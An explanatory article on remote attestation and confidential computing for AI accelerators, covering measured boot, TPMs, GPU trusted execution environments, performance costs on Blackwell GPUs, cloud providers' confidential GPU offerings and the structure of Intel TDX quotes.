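# Remote attestation of AI accelerators: verifying firmware and code, and how cloud providers use it to assure clients

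## What remote attestation is and what a client can ask it to prove

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party, with signed evidence, what hardware, firmware and software it started with. (Firmware is the low-level software built into a device, which runs before anything else.) Network operators use it to keep tampered equipment off their networks, and manufacturers use it to decide whether a device may receive confidential software. Cloud providers have adopted it for artificial intelligence (AI) to try to show clients that prompts, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) reach only approved code on protected processors. These processors include the CPU, which is the general-purpose chip that runs a server, and AI accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of a model's arithmetic.

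Suppose a hospital rents accelerators from a cloud provider to summarise patient records with a language model, and does not want the provider's staff to see the records. Encryption protects the records on the network and on disk, but not while the model is processing them, because the arithmetic needs the actual values of the inputs and weights. Some techniques can compute on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, rates them too immature for running large models at the required scale and speed. The records must therefore be unencrypted in the rented machine's memory while the model runs, and on an ordinary server an administrator can read that memory.

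### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to such an arrangement. The data owner, here the hospital, wants to keep the records and the model's answers from both the company that built the model and the cloud provider. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights and architecture from the provider and the hospital, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. If the model has dangerous capabilities, its owner also worries about theft by states. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the guide cites, defines five levels of protection and strongly recommends hardware-isolated computing for the top two.

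The service provider runs the machines and has little of its own to keep secret. It wants to host the other two parties, so it has to convince them that neither its staff nor an intruder who has taken over a staff account can read the records or the weights. It also cares what the model owner's program does, because any patient records the program leaked would come from the provider's machines.

One company may have two of these roles. If the cloud provider also owns the model, the hospital has to guard against a single company that controls both the machine and the program running on it.

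### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length number called the file's hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal characters. On the Linux machine in the tutorial *TPM 101*, for example, the hash of the kernel, the core of the operating system, begins 88e11de3. NIST, the US standards institute, considers a hash function secure if nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. With a secure hash function, any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of firmware, software or configuration that the machine records before running it.

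It is now possible to create two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) therefore advises against security chips that support no newer function. An attacker who could build a malicious program with the same hash as an approved one would pass every check described below.

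A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a document, they hash it and compute a signature from the hash and the private key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient checks the signature with the public key and the same hash function.

The recipient still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given holder. The key that signed the certificate may need a certificate too, which creates a chain ending in a root certificate that the recipient has chosen to trust and stored in advance. Microsoft's *Trusted Launch FAQ* describes one such chain for the Azure cloud. A root certificate valid until June 2048 covers an intermediate authority called Global Virtual TPM CA - 01, whose certificate covers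 the signing key of an individual virtual machine. A client who holds the root certificate can check every certificate below it.

For a physical chip, the manufacturer usually owns the root and certifies a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. The signature is then evidence that this particular chip produced the report, provided nobody has extracted the key or cheated in the factory. No further check supports those two assumptions. The hardware and fixed code at this level are the root of trust, which the client has to assume is correct.

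### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel loads everything else. An attacker who replaces an early stage can control all the later ones. Security engineers have developed two defences against this, which differ greatly despite their similar names.

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next, and the machine does not start if a signature is missing or invalid. Measured boot instead has each stage hash the next one and store the hash. As Microsoft explains, it never halts the machine, whatever the hash is.

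Secure boot alone gives the distant hospital little assurance, because the hospital cannot see whether the provider turned it on. Even with secure boot on, a machine will still start an old, properly signed version of its software that has a known vulnerability. Measured boot leaves a record that the hospital can examine, but it does not stop bad code from running. Machines commonly use both, and both need upkeep. For example, Microsoft (2026) told customers to update certain Azure virtual machines because the secure boot certificates it had issued in 2011 would begin to expire in June 2026.

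The record in measured boot needs protection from the code it describes. A common solution is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, by the rule

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. The register usually starts at zero, as Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, notes, and after three stages it holds H(H(H(0 || firmware) || bootloader) || kernel), with each name standing for that stage's measurement.

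Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the table below replaces H with a three-digit stand-in that multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The two right-hand columns show the same boot with an altered bootloader.

| Stage | Measurement | Register | Measurement (bootloader altered) | Register (bootloader altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
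| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 158 | 402 | 641 | 885 |
| Kernel | 903 | 777 | 903 | 648 |

The kernel is identical in both runs, but the final values differ because the change in the bootloader carries forward. The order of measurement also affects the final value. If the machine measured the same kernel before the same bootloader, the register would end at 597.

An attacker who wrote the altered bootloader also controls what it records about the kernel. With this toy arithmetic, the attacker could record 032 instead of 903 and get 777, the approved value. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a feasible way to find a measurement that turns the wrong old value into the right new one. The altered bootloader also can't keep its own hash out of the register, because the firmware put it there before the bootloader began to run. The register returns to zero only when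 the machine restarts and runs the trusted first code again.

The final value is a fingerprint of the whole sequence and does not reveal which stage changed, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. The log is not signed, but a checker can detect a false entry by recomputing the chain from the log and comparing the result with the register. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that an operating system often loads its parts in varying order, so there may be no single correct final value. The checker then has to confirm the log and judge each entry separately.

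The whole chain depends on the first measurement. The code that takes this measurement has not itself been measured, so if an attacker has changed it, the rest of the chain cannot be trusted. Fedorkow and colleagues add that the maker of the security chip cannot guarantee this code, which usually sits in the machine's own boot memory. The machine's manufacturer has to secure it by other means, such as making it impossible to rewrite.

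### From report to decision

A record kept inside a machine is useful to a remote client only once it has been sent out and checked. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, names the roles in that exchange. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence on behalf of the relying party, which acts on the result. In one of the paper's examples, the relying party is a healthcare system that withholds records from a machine not known to be in a good state.

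The verifier needs certificates for the device's signing key, and it needs reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware or software should produce. Both typically come from the manufacturer. For example, in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, NVIDIA commits to supplying both for its network cards and switches.

The exchange then runs as follows:

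1. The verifier chooses a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the machine.
2. The machine's security hardware puts the nonce and the recorded measurements into an attestation report and signs it. (TPM and Intel documents call the report a quote.)
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root, checks the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
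4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and passes its result to the relying party.
5. The relying party decides. The hospital sends the records or withholds them; a model owner releases or withholds the key that decrypts the weights.

Without the nonce, a dishonest provider could save a good report in March, change the software in April, and give the March report to every client who asked. The nonce prevents this, but it proves only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements may date from a boot several weeks earlier, and the machine's state may change a moment after the signature, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. Breaking into a running program through a bug doesn't change the boot measurements.

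The hospital must also decide who runs the verifier. It can run the checks on its own computers. It can forward the machine's report to a verifier it trusts, an arrangement Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check. Or the machine can obtain a signed result from a verifier in advance and present it to each client, like a passport. Having someone else run the checks is often sensible because the evidence is complicated, but if the hospital relies on the cloud provider's own verifier, it is still trusting the provider it wanted to check.

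According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, a service in every Azure cluster checks each host before allowing it to handle customer data. The service checks, among other things, that secure boot is active and debugging is disabled, and it blocks all communication with a host that fails until staff have investigated. This protects customers against tampered machines, but Microsoft is both the verifier and the relying party here, so the result gives no assurance to a customer who doesn't trust Microsoft.

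### Protected memory

A machine could report its software accurately and still leave its memory open to an administrator. The hospital therefore also needs isolation, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing its memory. Even the operating system outside it has no access. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware also disables debugging tools inside the TEE, since they would let an outsider watch or alter the program, and the TEE can produce a signed report of the code it is running.

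Cloud providers usually divide a physical computer into virtual machines and rent those out. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor controls them all. Normally the hypervisor, and therefore anyone who controls it, can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a CPU's TEE, which prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory.

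Existing software runs in a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the trusted computing base is larger than for a TEE around one small program because it includes a complete operating system. The trusted computing base is everything that must be neither faulty nor malicious for the guarantee to hold, so a flaw in any of the operating system's services may expose the records.

Isolation and attestation depend on each other. Without an attestation report, the hospital could not tell a confidential virtual machine from an ordinary one that the provider had also called confidential.

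### Why the accelerator needs its own evidence

An AI accelerator usually sits on a separate board, with its own memory and firmware. The CPU's report covers what the CPU's hardware measured, and a hash of the confidential virtual machine can't be used to check the accelerator's firmware. Yet the model runs on the accelerator, so the records and the weights have to be sent there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone may read the data as it moves between the chips, or may get around the protection by using the accelerator's own debugging features, such as memory dumps and performance counters.

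Birkholz and colleagues use a large network router with a chassis and several slots to illustrate the general problem. Each slot boots separately and produces its own evidence. A main slot collects all the evidence, and the verifier can trust the router only after appraising every part. An AI server has the same structure. Each accelerator has its own boot chain and signs its own report, so for a server with eight accelerators, the verifier has to check eight reports as well as the CPU's.

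Trusted platform modules brought attestation to ordinary computers in the early 2000s, but they did not hide a computer's memory from its operator. Intel's SGX added this protection in 2015 with enclaves, which are TEEs for a single program or part of one. AMD's SEV-SNP in 2021 and Intel's TDX in 2023 protected whole virtual machines, but still only on the CPU. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with its own TEE, and NVIDIA opened the feature to early users in July 2023.

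### What the hospital has to establish

The question "Is this machine attested?" is too broad for the hospital, because an attestation can verify one property of the machine without checking another.

The hospital needs to know that the hardware is genuine. The certificate chain proves this if the manufacturer has protected its keys and nobody has extracted the device's private key from the chip.

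The client needs to know that the firmware on the CPU and every accelerator is an approved version. The verifier compares measurements of the firmware with the manufacturer's reference values, and a match identifies the version. The verifier relies on its policy to determine whether that version has a known security hole, and someone has to keep that policy up to date.

The software that handles the records also needs approval. The chip manufacturer did not write this software, so it cannot supply a reference value for it. The value has to come from the model owner, the provider, or someone who has built the software independently.

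The hospital needs to know that the report comes from the machine that will receive its records. A provider could answer the hospital's challenge with a valid report from a genuine, well-configured machine and send the records to a different one. Security researchers call this a relay attack, and the nonce does not prevent it, because the genuine machine signs the fresh number as it would any other. The hospital may also care which genuine machine it is dealing with. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, even if other laptops of the same make are healthy.

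Finally, the hospital has to find the program's behaviour acceptable. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so a program that copies every prompt to a log file has as valid a hash as one that deletes them. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the equipment's owner to determine that a correctly identified package is the right one for the job. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the data owner to be able to trace its data through the program and confirm that nothing saves or copies it for later access. If the hospital cannot do this, its records may still be handled properly, but it has to trust the model owner's word as well as the hardware.

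## Choosing a hardware arrangement and counting its cost

How much the hospital can check depends on which chips in the machine decrypt its records, and on whether those chips can sign reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to combine a CPU with an accelerator. Each requires the hospital to trust different parts of the machine, and the large clouds do not rent out all three.

### Which chips decrypt the records

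In the arrangement with the fewest trusted parts, the accelerator has its own TEE and nothing else in the machine can decrypt the data. The accelerator generates the key itself or gets it from a key management service, a server that stores keys and releases one only if an attestation report satisfies the owner's policy. The CPU only passes encrypted data back and forth, so the hospital doesn't need to trust its operating system or hypervisor. However, every step that uses unencrypted text must then run on the accelerator, including preparatory work that servers normally do on the CPU, such as splitting a prompt into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Neither Azure nor Google Cloud lists a confidential machine of this kind.

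Those two clouds do rent out a TEE on the CPU paired with a TEE on the accelerator. A confidential virtual machine on the CPU decrypts the records, prepares them, and re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, which decrypts them inside its own protected memory. The accelerator's report is not enough by itself because, as Intel explains in the documentation for its verifier service, the CPU's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it. A provider that controlled the program on the CPU could copy the records there and then pass them to a genuine GPU.

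A provider can attach an accelerator that has no TEE of its own to a TEE on the CPU, for example by letting only the CPU cores assigned to the TEE communicate with it. Or the provider can treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE, so that an accelerator attached to that machine is inside the boundary by definition. Either way, data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" and want additional protections on the accelerator, such as isolation and disabled debugging.

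Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research design of this last sort. A small loader program runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the data and sends it to the accelerator. The loader accepts only code that the company's build server has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed it. A TPM measures the loader's boot, and a key server withholds the decryption keys if the measurement is wrong. Anthropic considers the methods for sharing encrypted CPU memory with an accelerator too immature to use, so for now it relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. A client could therefore verify the loader but would have to trust the hypervisor beneath it.

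| Arrangement | What the hospital has to trust | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator TEE alone | The accelerator's hardware and firmware, the program running on it, and any outside key service | The accelerator's report |
| CPU TEE and accelerator TEE | Both chips and their firmware, plus the operating system, GPU driver and model software in the confidential virtual machine | A report from each chip, and the software measured in the virtual machine |
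| CPU TEE with an ordinary accelerator | The CPU's TEE and its software, the accelerator's firmware and debugging settings, and everyone with access to the connection between the chips | The CPU side only |

### How the records reach the GPU

Pairing two TEEs creates a problem. The CPU's TEE keeps outside devices out of the virtual machine's memory, and the GPU is an outside device. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the workaround that NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, the generation of GPUs that includes the H100:

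1. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret key. They do this over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol by which a device proves its identity, reports measurements and agrees keys with a host.
2. The driver encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the virtual machine has deliberately left open to outside devices.
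3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and add-on boards, and decrypts it into protected memory on its own side.
4. Results return by the same route in the opposite direction.

The hypervisor can read the bounce buffer, but the data there is encrypted. It also can't change the data undetected, because the encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if the contents change. Both ends also count the messages and use the count when encrypting and decrypting. If an attacker records a message and resends it later, decryption fails because the receiver's count has increased.

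Bounce buffers slow transfers because the machine has to copy everything into the open region and out again. Newer hardware can avoid this with two standards. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device to its TEE and then exchange data with it directly. With IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), the hardware at each end of the PCIe connection encrypts the traffic. The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support the standards, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must let the encrypted traffic through.

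NVIDIA built support for direct encrypted access into Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, but support in the rest of the machine has been slower to arrive. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still wrote of it as a future alternative. The Blackwell server in a June 2026 benchmark, described below, still used bounce buffers because the necessary hardware and driver support had not shipped for it. Microsoft demonstrated TDISP at its 2026 Ignite conference, but for network traffic, not GPUs. A client renting a confidential Blackwell machine should therefore assume that it uses bounce buffers unless the provider documents otherwise.

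In confidential mode, a Hopper or Blackwell GPU disables its hardware debugging interface and performance counters, and it limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health data. These restrictions stop anyone from using debugging tools to get around the encryption. NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. According to NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so the hospital would notice if the provider had used it.

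### One GPU or eight

A large model may not fit in one GPU's memory, so providers often spread it over several GPUs in the same server. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between GPUs. Those results derive from the patient records, so the hospital has to ask whether NVLink carries them encrypted, which depends on the GPU generation and the mode the provider runs it in.

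| Hardware and mode | GPUs per virtual machine | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| B200, single-GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| B200 or B300, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000, single-GPU | 1 | Encrypted | None |

In single-GPU mode, several customers can share a server, each with their own confidential virtual machine and GPU. Protected PCIe, Hopper's multi-GPU mode, gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switch chips that connect them. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance. One customer uses all the GPUs and switches, so other customers' software can't access them, but anyone who tapped the connections inside the server could read the traffic. Because the switches handle unencrypted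 data, NVIDIA has them also produce measurements for the verifier.

A second weakness of Protected PCIe is that it cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. Each key is safe for only a limited number of messages, and when the message counter runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. In 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys, so a provider running a busy service has to schedule restarts, and a careful client has to attest the machine again after each one.

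Multi-GPU support on Blackwell is recent. NVIDIA's August 2025 software allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, though the company expected to lift the limit later. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system, a design for running packaged applications in TEEs, now list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. The design requires the provider to put every GPU in the server into confidential mode. For multi-GPU use, the provider must also assign them all to one virtual machine, so a customer who needs only four of the eight GPUs can't share the server.

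Encrypting the connections does not necessarily mean that data is encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the H100 and B200 as decrypting data when it enters protected memory, where access controls keep other software out. The memory of these GPUs shares a package with the processor, which makes the wires between them hard to reach. NVIDIA does list encryption of memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are separate from the processor. The benchmark paper discussed next describes the B200's memory as encrypted, but without testing the security guarantee. A client who needs encrypted memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm it for the exact model. NVIDIA claims protection only against basic physical attacks, such as a device recording PCIe traffic, and excludes sophisticated ones.

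### How much speed the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same GPUs and disks, once with GPU protection on in an Intel TDX virtual machine and once with both GPU protection and TDX off. The protections reduced a language model's throughput (tokens produced per second) by about 1–3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30–40% with unmodified serving software or an unfavourable workload. The table gives some individual results.

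| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests of simultaneous users; 6.5% in the worst case |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% of throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14% of throughput |
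| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs | 13% more time per step |

The arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed in every case. Protection slows the communication around it, starting with the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command has to pass through an encrypted channel, which raised its cost from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's test, or about 12 microseconds extra. They propose a simple rule for the delay in generating one token for each user:

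extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

When Asad and Grunseid ran the model Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the CPU issued about 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds per command, the rule predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds, and they measured 2.3. The rule was less accurate in a synthetic test with 181 commands, where it also predicts 2.2 milliseconds but they measured 3.7. On a machine with eight protected GPUs, the extra delay per command rose to about 31 microseconds. They therefore treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

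This delay does not depend on how long the GPU takes to do its work. A larger model or a larger batch of users makes each step longer, so the delay becomes a smaller share of it. In the vLLM test, with eight requests running together, the 2.3 milliseconds lengthened each step by half. The software can also record a sequence of commands in advance, called a CUDA graph, and launch it with a single command. In the synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

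The 34–39% loss on Qwen3-8B has another cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU is already computing the next one. In confidential mode the copy blocks everything else, so the GPU sits idle until it finishes. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and throughput from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid modified the software so that a separate worker does the copying, and report that this removes nearly all of the loss. Their main evidence comes from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose steps take longer, so the delay would have mattered less anyway. They also report a direct comparison on one GPU, in which the change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds and matched the unprotected speed. These modifications were not yet standard in the software that most providers install, so a client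 comparing offers should ask which version is running.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that better software cannot remove. It reduced the speed of copying between GPUs by 11–18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. How much this slows the service depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange a lot while the model reads the prompt, which it does all at once, and much less while it generates the answer token by token, so the percentage slowdown is smaller for longer answers. On eight GPUs, the performance loss for MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 14% with 256-token answers to about 1–4% with 2,048-token answers. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, and on four GPUs it delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput with about half the loss.

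The hospital's workload is close to the kind that slows down most, since it sends long patient records and wants short summaries. Asad and Grunseid tested prompts of 32,000 tokens with 256-token answers, although they had turned off some of the usual optimisations. When they split part of each layer's arithmetic between two GPUs, which then had to exchange results at every layer, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% of its throughput. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, lost only 1.9% when they instead assigned different requests and different parts of the model to different GPUs. A hospital should ask for a test with prompts and answers like its own, because the provider's average is a poor guide to how much they would slow down.

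NVIDIA's figures are similar, but worse than its headline suggests. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance on Blackwell, but its results for Qwen3.5-397B on the newer B300 show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. The largest loss occurred with 128 simultaneous requests and prompts and answers of equal length.

Neither test covers all the delays in a deployment. Moving data from the CPU to the GPU is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 with that mode off. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of model weights takes 10 to 29 seconds instead of 2. The extra time matters if the provider often swaps models, but hardly at all if the weights stay on the GPU for weeks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to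 perform attestation or start the confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once at startup and adds no delay to individual requests.

The problem is harder for models too large for one server, because confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally make through their network cards. The data has to travel through both servers' CPUs instead, using the slow encrypted path at each end. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to remove this detour once both the GPU and the network card support it, but they have not measured transfers with or without TDISP.

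### What the large clouds rent out

Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have made different choices, and the hospital can verify different things on each.

| Cloud machine | CPU protection | Accelerator | Report signed by the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCadsH100v5 | AMD SEV-SNP | One H100 | Yes |
| Google Cloud A3 (a3-highgpu-1g) | Intel TDX | One H100 | Yes |
| Google Cloud G4 (g4-standard-48) | AMD SEV | One RTX PRO 6000 | Yes |
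| AWS instances with accelerators | AWS Nitro System | Various GPUs, Trainium or Inferentia | None documented |

Microsoft lists one family of confidential GPU machines on Azure. Customers have been able to start attestation requests themselves since Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) of that family. They can check the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's remote verifier service or by running NVIDIA's verifier program on a machine of their choice.

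Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists two confidential GPU machines, the A3, which became generally available in July 2025, and the G4, which followed in August 2026. The G4 is available in far more locations, but its CPU protection is weaker. It uses AMD's original SEV, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA recommends the later SEV-SNP because it also guards against a hypervisor tampering with that memory.

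The G4 also gives the hospital weaker evidence about the CPU. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, customers can request a report signed by the processor's hardware on SEV-SNP and TDX machines. On a machine with plain SEV, the signature comes from a virtual TPM, software that Google manages. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a customer that chose the G4 because it needed hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. Google's technical documentation supports this for the GPU but not for the CPU. A hospital that does not want to trust Google for evidence about the CPU should choose the A3, where Intel's hardware can sign the report.

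Google's own verifier, Google Cloud Attestation, works only with SEV machines, so a G4 customer who uses it relies on Google both to sign and to check the CPU's evidence. Customers can write their own verifier instead. For the GPU, Google provides a tool that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and Google also describes sending the evidence to NVIDIA's service. A check run inside the virtual machine is only as trustworthy as that machine, so the hospital has to verify the CPU's report first.

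In June 2026 Google made an independent verifier, Intel Trust Authority, generally available for Confidential Space, a Google product that lets several organisations combine data without showing it to each other or to Google. Intel's service normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking. Each chip's evidence then goes to its manufacturer, which the hospital already has to trust, and the cloud provider takes no part in the decision.

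AWS instead uses its Nitro System, which combines custom hardware with a small hypervisor and which AWS designed to give its staff no way into a customer's virtual machine. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS promises the same protection for data that customers send to GPUs and to its own accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia. In effect, this is the arrangement that treats a whole virtual machine as the TEE and attaches an accelerator to it.

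Customers could not check the software on such a machine until AWS (2025) introduced instance attestation. A customer builds a machine image, a file holding the operating system and all the programs, and obtains a reference measurement of its contents. When the machine starts, a virtual TPM called NitroTPM provides a measurement to compare with the reference. AWS's key management service can withhold a key if the two differ. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a company talk, the feature also works on machines with GPUs and AI accelerators.

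A client can therefore attest the software that runs alongside a Trainium chip, including its driver. AWS documents no report signed by the chip, so the client has to trust AWS for the chip's identity and firmware. AWS also includes the ban on staff access in its service terms, and AWS (2026) cites an outside review in 2023 and a new component that isolates virtual machines, which AWS has verified mathematically. These assurances are useful to a hospital worried about a dishonest AWS employee, but less useful to one that distrusts the company, because AWS designs the hardware and supplies the TPM used to attest it.

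Google does not let customers attach its own AI chips, called TPUs, to confidential virtual machines. AMD's processors provide the CPU protection in two of the machines above, but neither Azure nor Google lists a confidential machine with an AMD accelerator. Google runs Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but the only Blackwell GPU it lists for ordinary customers' confidential machines is the RTX PRO 6000.

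The machines that Azure and Google list also have only one GPU each, which limits the models that the hospital can use. Azure's H100 has 94 gigabytes of memory, according to Microsoft. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves some room for the prompts, but at two bytes it needs 140 gigabytes and does not fit. Google does not support joining its confidential GPU machines into a cluster, so renting more of them would not help. To run a larger model and still get signed reports from both the CPU and the accelerators, the hospital would need its own eight-GPU server or a different provider.

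## Checking the confidential virtual machine on the CPU

In NVIDIA's arrangement, the hospital has to check the CPU before the GPU, because the confidential virtual machine receives the decrypted records first and runs the GPU's driver. The GPU check often starts in the virtual machine too. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program inside the virtual machine that sends the GPU a nonce and verifies the report it returns. A provider that had altered this program could make it pass a GPU without checking it.

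### How an Intel machine produces a quote

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. The TDX Module, a piece of Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU, keeps each trust domain isolated and stores its measurements. Intel (2023) describes how these measurements become a quote:

1. A program in the virtual machine requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own data, such as the hospital's nonce.
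2. The TDX Module adds the virtual machine's measurements. The CPU adds a measurement of the TDX Module itself and an authentication code, a short value computed from the report and a secret key in the hardware.
3. Only an enclave on the same machine can check that code, so the report is still useless to a distant client. A program called the quoting enclave checks it and signs the report with an attestation key. The signed result is the quote.

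The cloud provider runs the service that hosts the quoting enclave and carries the messages to and from it. The provider can therefore block a quote, but it can't forge one without the enclave's private key.

The quoting enclave generated the attestation key itself, so the hospital needs a reason to trust the key. A second Intel enclave on the machine provides one. Only this enclave can derive the provisioning certification key, a private key unique to the processor and its patch level. The quoting enclave sends it a hash of the new attestation key and proof of its own identity. The second enclave confirms that the request came from the same machine and signs it with the provisioning certification key. Intel publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

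The verifier follows this chain from Intel's root certificate, which leads to the provisioning key's certificate. The provisioning key certifies the quoting enclave and its attestation key, and the attestation key signs the quote. Intel allows other organisations to supply their own quoting enclaves, so the verifier must also check which enclave signed the quote. An attacker who extracted a machine's provisioning key could certify their own attestation key and sign any quote they liked.

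### What the quote contains

The measurements in a TDX quote are SHA-384 hashes, 48 bytes long. The table gives Intel's name for each important field and what the field shows.

| Field | What it shows |
|---|---|
| MRTD | A hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, which typically holds its virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Four registers that software extends after the start, in the same way as TPM registers |
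| MRSEAM | Which build of the TDX Module isolates the virtual machine |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | Security version numbers for the TDX components |
| TDATTRIBUTES | Whether debugging is on, and other security settings |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Labels set when the virtual machine was created, which are not hashes of anything the hardware examined |
| REPORTDATA | The 64 bytes that software in the virtual machine supplied |

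By convention, the virtual firmware extends RTMR0 and RTMR1, while the operating system and the programs it runs extend RTMR2 and RTMR3. Intel refers customers to the firmware vendor for the correct values of the first two registers, to the operating system vendor for RTMR2, and to the application owner for RTMR3.

A security version number rises only when an update affects security, so two builds with the same number may still differ. The debug flag is the lowest bit of TDATTRIBUTES. If it is 1, the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's private memory and the state of its CPU, which removes the protection the hospital is paying for. Intel reserves the next seven bits for similar flags and advises clients not to trust a virtual machine unless all eight are zero.

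REPORTDATA can hold a nonce, a hash of a longer document, or a public key for an encrypted connection. The signature proves that software in this virtual machine supplied those bytes, but not that they are true, so the client also needs to check the measurements of the software that wrote them.

### What "UpToDate" means

The verifier compares the version numbers in the quote with signed lists of patch levels that Intel publishes. It works down from the newest level to the first one the machine meets, then reads that level's status and date. In Intel's sample list for a quoting enclave, version 6 is "UpToDate" and version 5, dated 11 November 2020, is "OutOfDate".

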